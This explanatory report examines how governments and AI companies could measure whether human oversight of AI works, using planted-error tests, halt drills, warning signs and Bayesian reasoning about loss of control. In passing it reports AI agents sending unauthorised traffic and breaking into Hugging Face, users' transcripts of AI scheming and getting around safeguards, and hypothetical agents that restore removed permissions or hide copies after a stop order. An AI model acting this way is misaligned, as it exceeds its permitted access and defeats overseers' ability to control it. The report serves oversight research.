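The Act is stricter with the companies that supply these systems than with the organisations that use them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that suppliers must design for oversight and explain how to carry it out, but users have no clear duty to implement all of those measures. Users must still assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also describes an uneven division of responsibility for automation bias. A supplier can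 warn reviewers not to trust the software too much, but the agency decides whether they get six minutes or 36 seconds for each case.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026), but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards needed to apply the rules were late. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime, but agencies can introduce many more systems before the duty to design for oversight takes effect.

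### Who can stop the system, and when?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control away when they arrange organisations so that nobody can say no. They ask AI companies and users of their systems, including ministries, three sets of questions. Who inside can stop the system, and who is accountable for letting it run? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI helps build new AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a figure that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has used or tested one.

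Naming the official who approved an AI agent and its purpose is more practical than naming a person for every important decision, as some propose. That official can study one system properly and answer for how it works. An official whose name appears on 10,000 decisions a day cannot know what is in them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues model outside checks on bank supervision. Supervisors need pay that the bank doesn't control and a series of steps that escalate from questions to orders. They also need the power to act and the willingness to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measures before the bank collapsed in 2023. When a government supervises its own software, there is the added problem that the supervisor and the agency may answer to the same minister. An independent auditor could report to parliament instead,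 but someone would still need the authority to stop the system.

They propose that AI companies publish how long each new generation of systems took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The danger is that unanswered questions pile up from one version to the next, though checking doesn't have to be faster than building. An agency that received a new version every three months and needed five months to check each one would have checked only two of four versions after a year, and not the one in use. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its significance only after an audit in July.

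Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposals with 50 older arrangements, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. They call these illustrations, not proof that the same methods will work for AI. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose.

They accept that naming a responsible person does not help when a system acts faster than people can respond. They think letting such a system run should count as an irreversible decision, which either needs two people's approval beforehand or should not happen. For example, if software is allowed to cut off a town's electricity within a second to protect the rest of the network, officials have to decide in advance when it may do so, how long the cut may last and which hospitals must keep their power.

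## What observations would support or refute the claim?

Officials can name an owner for every AI agent and cap its spending without knowing whether either safeguard works. If they measured how well the safeguards work, the results would also test the argument that AI could take government out of human control.

| Premise | What to measure | Would support the premise | Would count against it | Who has the data? |
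|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time per review, compared with the time a careful review takes | Reviewers get much less time than they need | They get enough time even as cases multiply | Case software can record it, but the US military has not published it for strikes on Iran |
| Speed | Share of decisions no person sees | The share rises with volume | People keep up | Two AI companies publish partial figures |
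| Supervision | Share of planted errors that pass every check | Most pass | Few pass | Airports and laboratories run such tests |
| Supervision | How often people overrule the software, and how often they are right | They miss most of its mistakes | They mostly overrule it when it is wrong | Experiments and a few studies of courts and agencies |
| Supervision | Time from error to detection and halt | Longer than the response window | Shorter than the response window | Inquiries and companies' incident reports |
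| Delegation | Urgent work done in a drill without AI | Staff miss deadlines, by more each year | Staff meet the deadlines | Apparently nobody |
| Delegation | Tasks handed to AI and tasks taken back | AI keeps tasks it does badly | Agencies take those tasks back | US inventories count uses of AI, but not withdrawals after failures |
| Divergence | Share of harms reversed in time | Many become permanent | Agencies reverse nearly all | Mostly inquiries, years later |
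| Divergence | Official results, compared with an independent survey | Official figures improve while people report worse service | The two agree | Some national surveys, such as those on crime |

Evidence for one premise can leave the others untested. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from company figures that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week out of perhaps 50 to 100 million, and people read about 50. This strongly supports the speed premise for those two companies. It is weak evidence about the supervision premise, because the software might catch nearly every serious problem in the transcripts people don't read.

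### Good software or an inattentive reviewer?

If a reviewer seldom overrules the software, planted errors can show whether the software is excellent or the reviewer isn't reading the files. Suppose two offices each mix 50 files about fictional claimants, all containing a known mistake, into 1,000 real ones. In both offices, the reviewer overrules the software in five real cases, and senior staff confirm that the reviewer was right each time.

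| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught | 5 | 5 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Estimated real errors in 1,000 cases | About 6 | 25 |
| Estimated real errors missed | About 1 | 20 |

The estimate comes from a simple division:

*estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught*

The two offices have the same overrule rate, but office A has good software and a careful reviewer, while office B has poor software and a reviewer who misses four errors in five. With only 50 planted errors, though, office B's true catch rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent, which would mean between 15 and 45 real errors.

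The method also depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If staff plant only wrong dates, they won't learn whether the reviewer would notice that the software had ignored a medical report. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, adds that anyone who learns what is in a test set can prepare for it, so testers should keep the set secret and change it regularly.

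Planting errors also gives the reviewer more reason to stay alert, because it raises the share of files with a mistake, in office A from about 0.6 to about 5 per cent. A one-off test may therefore make ordinary reviewing look better than it is. This is less of a problem in an office that plants errors all year, because the extra alertness becomes normal.

The error rate affects AI reviewers too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers planted wrong figures in drafts about companies' finances and told an AI model how common the errors were. The model could look up the true figures one line at a time. When told that 2 per cent of drafts had an error, it looked up nothing in three out of four cases. It caught a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. The experiment did not directly measure how people behave, but it gives agencies a reason to test their AI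 checkers at realistic error rates.

Other fields already run tests using planted cases whose correct answers are known. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US airport security agency adds fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has planted failures in AI agents' records to test monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what that software flags.

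Testers should also plant errors in cases that the software doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI review in a US food-assistance programme. Review of flagged cases alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect. Adding ordinary human review of other cases raised that to 27, because there were some kinds of error the AI couldn't detect.

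### Should people skim every case or study a few?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes an experiment that bears directly on the supervision premise. Its hypothesis is that when volume is high, auditing a sample of tightly limited decisions catches more errors than having people approve each one. If people who approve every decision catch the same share of errors as volume rises, the hypothesis fails, and that result would also weaken the case that high volume makes human review ineffective. The paper reports no experimental results.

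The outcome probably depends on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose software makes 800 decisions a day, 16 of them wrong, and one reviewer has eight hours to check them. The reviewer can spend 36 seconds on every case or six minutes on each of 80 cases. If careful reading catches 90 per cent of the errors in the sample, the reviewer will find one or two of the 16 on average, or 9 per cent. Skimming every case would find more if it caught even 10 per cent of the errors.

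But if one faulty rule caused all 16 errors, finding one could lead staff to the rest. The sample then has nearly a four-in-five chance of exposing the fault. An experiment that counted only the individual errors caught would miss this advantage.

### Testing the halt and the return to manual work

A high catch rate shows that reviewers can spot errors, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that effective oversight also requires interventions that work. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A faster alarm would have saved at most 15 minutes in that incident, whereas most of the delay in the Hugging Face break-in came before anyone noticed it.

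Average times can hide what happens in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. If people kept reviewing 50 transcripts a week, they would need 100 weeks to finish. A company would presumably speed up its reviews in an emergency, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. An agency should therefore test how quickly it can halt a system when thousands of alarms arrive at once.

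Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight an organisation needs and the oversight it achieves. Reviewing more cases doesn't necessarily narrow the gap, because the need for review may grow faster. They propose examining, in retrospect, which defects escaped review and when people found them, though they consider this the most laborious of their oversight measures for AI companies to collect.

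A count of reversed errors can miss harm that lasts. An agency that repaid 10,000 wrongly stopped benefits could report that it had reversed every error, even if 200 of the recipients had already lost their homes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists, as a separate thing to measure, the effects that remain after someone has restored a system.

A different test of the delegation premise is to have an agency run for a while without its AI. Suppose a benefits office normally decides 10,000 claims a day, of which 600 are urgent. In a week-long drill without the AI, staff decide 1,000 a day. The backlog grows by 9,000 claims a day, but nobody with an urgent claim has to wait. If staff could decide only 500 a day in a drill three years later, they could no longer handle even the urgent claims. That decline would support the premise much more strongly than a survey in which managers called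 AI indispensable.

A drill can overstate an office's ability to pay claims by hand if managers know the date and bring back retired staff. A week-long drill also doesn't show whether people could keep doing the work for six months. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on RAND exercises built around an imagined robot insurgency. Such exercises can examine how officials would respond to a crisis, but they don't test whether an office could pay claims by hand.

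### Warning signs that people have proposed

Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped develop RAND's model of lost decision-making power, said in an interview with RAND that he would look for warning signs in how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. He considers trends more important than single measurements, because each transfer of a decision to AI may be reasonable by itself.

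Trends can also mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back. Measuring only the first few months would have overstated the tool's lasting influence. If reviewers overrule the software less often over time, the software might have improved, and that is the more likely explanation if they still catch as many planted errors as before.

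*Who's in Charge?* found that in feedback from users of AI assistants, conversations with the potential to disempower the user became more common over time, but it could not establish why. People might have come to rely on AI more, or different people might have started sending feedback.

Nobody knows what level of any of these signs should cause alarm, and RAND is still developing its agency audits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to find the critical thresholds for gradual disempowerment. The paper suggests long-term studies that might detect a loss of influence before the worst effects occur.

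*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) identifies 12 signs that people outside AI companies could observe, and rates each for how feasible it is to detect and how much it would reveal. The two that scored high on both are users' published transcripts of AI systems defying or manipulating them, and work out of proportion to the task, such as an agent disguising an entire program where a human attacker would change one function.

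Round-the-clock or inhumanly fast activity was the only sign rated low in value. The three experts consulted on behaviour thought an AI system could easily imitate a human timetable, or might work at an ordinary pace anyway. Speed is therefore a poor way to recognise a system that has escaped supervision, although it may make a system hard to supervise.

Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are more useful for studying government. Bollinger and colleagues rate them as easy to monitor and moderately revealing. They might show contracts gradually extending a system's role, or spending drifting from the policy ministers announced. Ordinary lobbying or a change of minister could produce the same pattern, so an investigator would still need to find out who made the decisions.

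Only the transcript method has had a large trial. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of AI "scheming", such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold. But people tend to share strange conversations, and more people may have been using agents by March, so the figures don't show how often AI systems behave this way.

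Bollinger and colleagues describe their framework as unvalidated. They built it in 12 weeks from published research and 14 interviews. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks after the framework appeared in June 2026, so researchers can now test it on a real case.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out a rival scheme adapted from the methods that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Bollinger and colleagues list its seven indicators, which include deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and changes in a system's behaviour. Because all seven concern what the AI does, they would not reveal that a ministry had become unable to manage without software that behaved perfectly.

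### What could count as evidence about a takeover?

No AI system has taken over a government, so nobody can study past cases to learn which warning signs come first. Researchers can test only some steps toward a takeover, such as whether an agent tries to restore permissions that someone has removed, and whether officials can disconnect it if it does.

These tests also need to be checked. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If both kinds of model pass equally often, passing is no evidence of which kind a government has bought. Testing deliberately bad models shows whether an evaluation works, just as planting errors in a benefits office shows whether its checks work.

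Permanent disempowerment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it, is even harder to observe. If people regained control, that would show the loss was not permanent, but ten years of failed attempts would not prove that it was, since the next attempt might succeed.

### How much should one result change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and a new observation changes them as follows:

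*new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will at some point cause a national government to lose effective control of a major agency. The table shows how each observation, on its own, would change that estimate. All the percentages are invented to illustrate the method.

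| Observation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major agency fails a drill without AI | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| It passes the drill | 40% | 80% | 11% |
| Its reviewers miss most planted errors | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| A year passes without a disaster | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| An AI company says people are in control | 90% | 95% | 19% |

The drill would provide the strongest evidence because its result would differ a lot depending on whether the claim was true. Missed planted errors would be weaker evidence, because other safeguards could still work. On these numbers, one year without incident would barely change the estimate, and ten would reduce the 20 per cent to about 14, but only if AI had the same abilities and authority throughout. Years in which agents only helped staff fill in forms are weak evidence about a government that lets them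 decide people's claims.

The same drill is much weaker evidence about a takeover. Suppose someone puts the chance of a takeover at 1 per cent, and thinks an agency would fail the drill 42 per cent of the time if one were coming and 28 per cent of the time otherwise. A failure would raise their estimate to only 1.5 per cent. The estimate should rise far more if an agent hid copies of itself and kept working after officials ordered it to stop, because such behaviour would be much rarer if takeover were impossible.

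Related observations should not count as separate evidence. Someone who tripled the odds for each of five agencies that failed a drill would reach a probability of 98 per cent. But if all five had bought the same system and dismissed the same kinds of staff, the later failures would add little evidence to the first.

AI companies' statements deserve the same treatment. A company has reason to reassure its customers whether or not its reviewers are keeping up. It may also gain from warnings that make its products seem powerful or encourage rules that burden its rivals. Bollinger and colleagues advise treating companies' safety disclosures like any other interested party's account of itself. An admission that goes against the company's interests, such as that its reviewers miss most planted errors, is more informative.

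Outside assessors have so far had limited access to AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company to date. The assessors had also planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.
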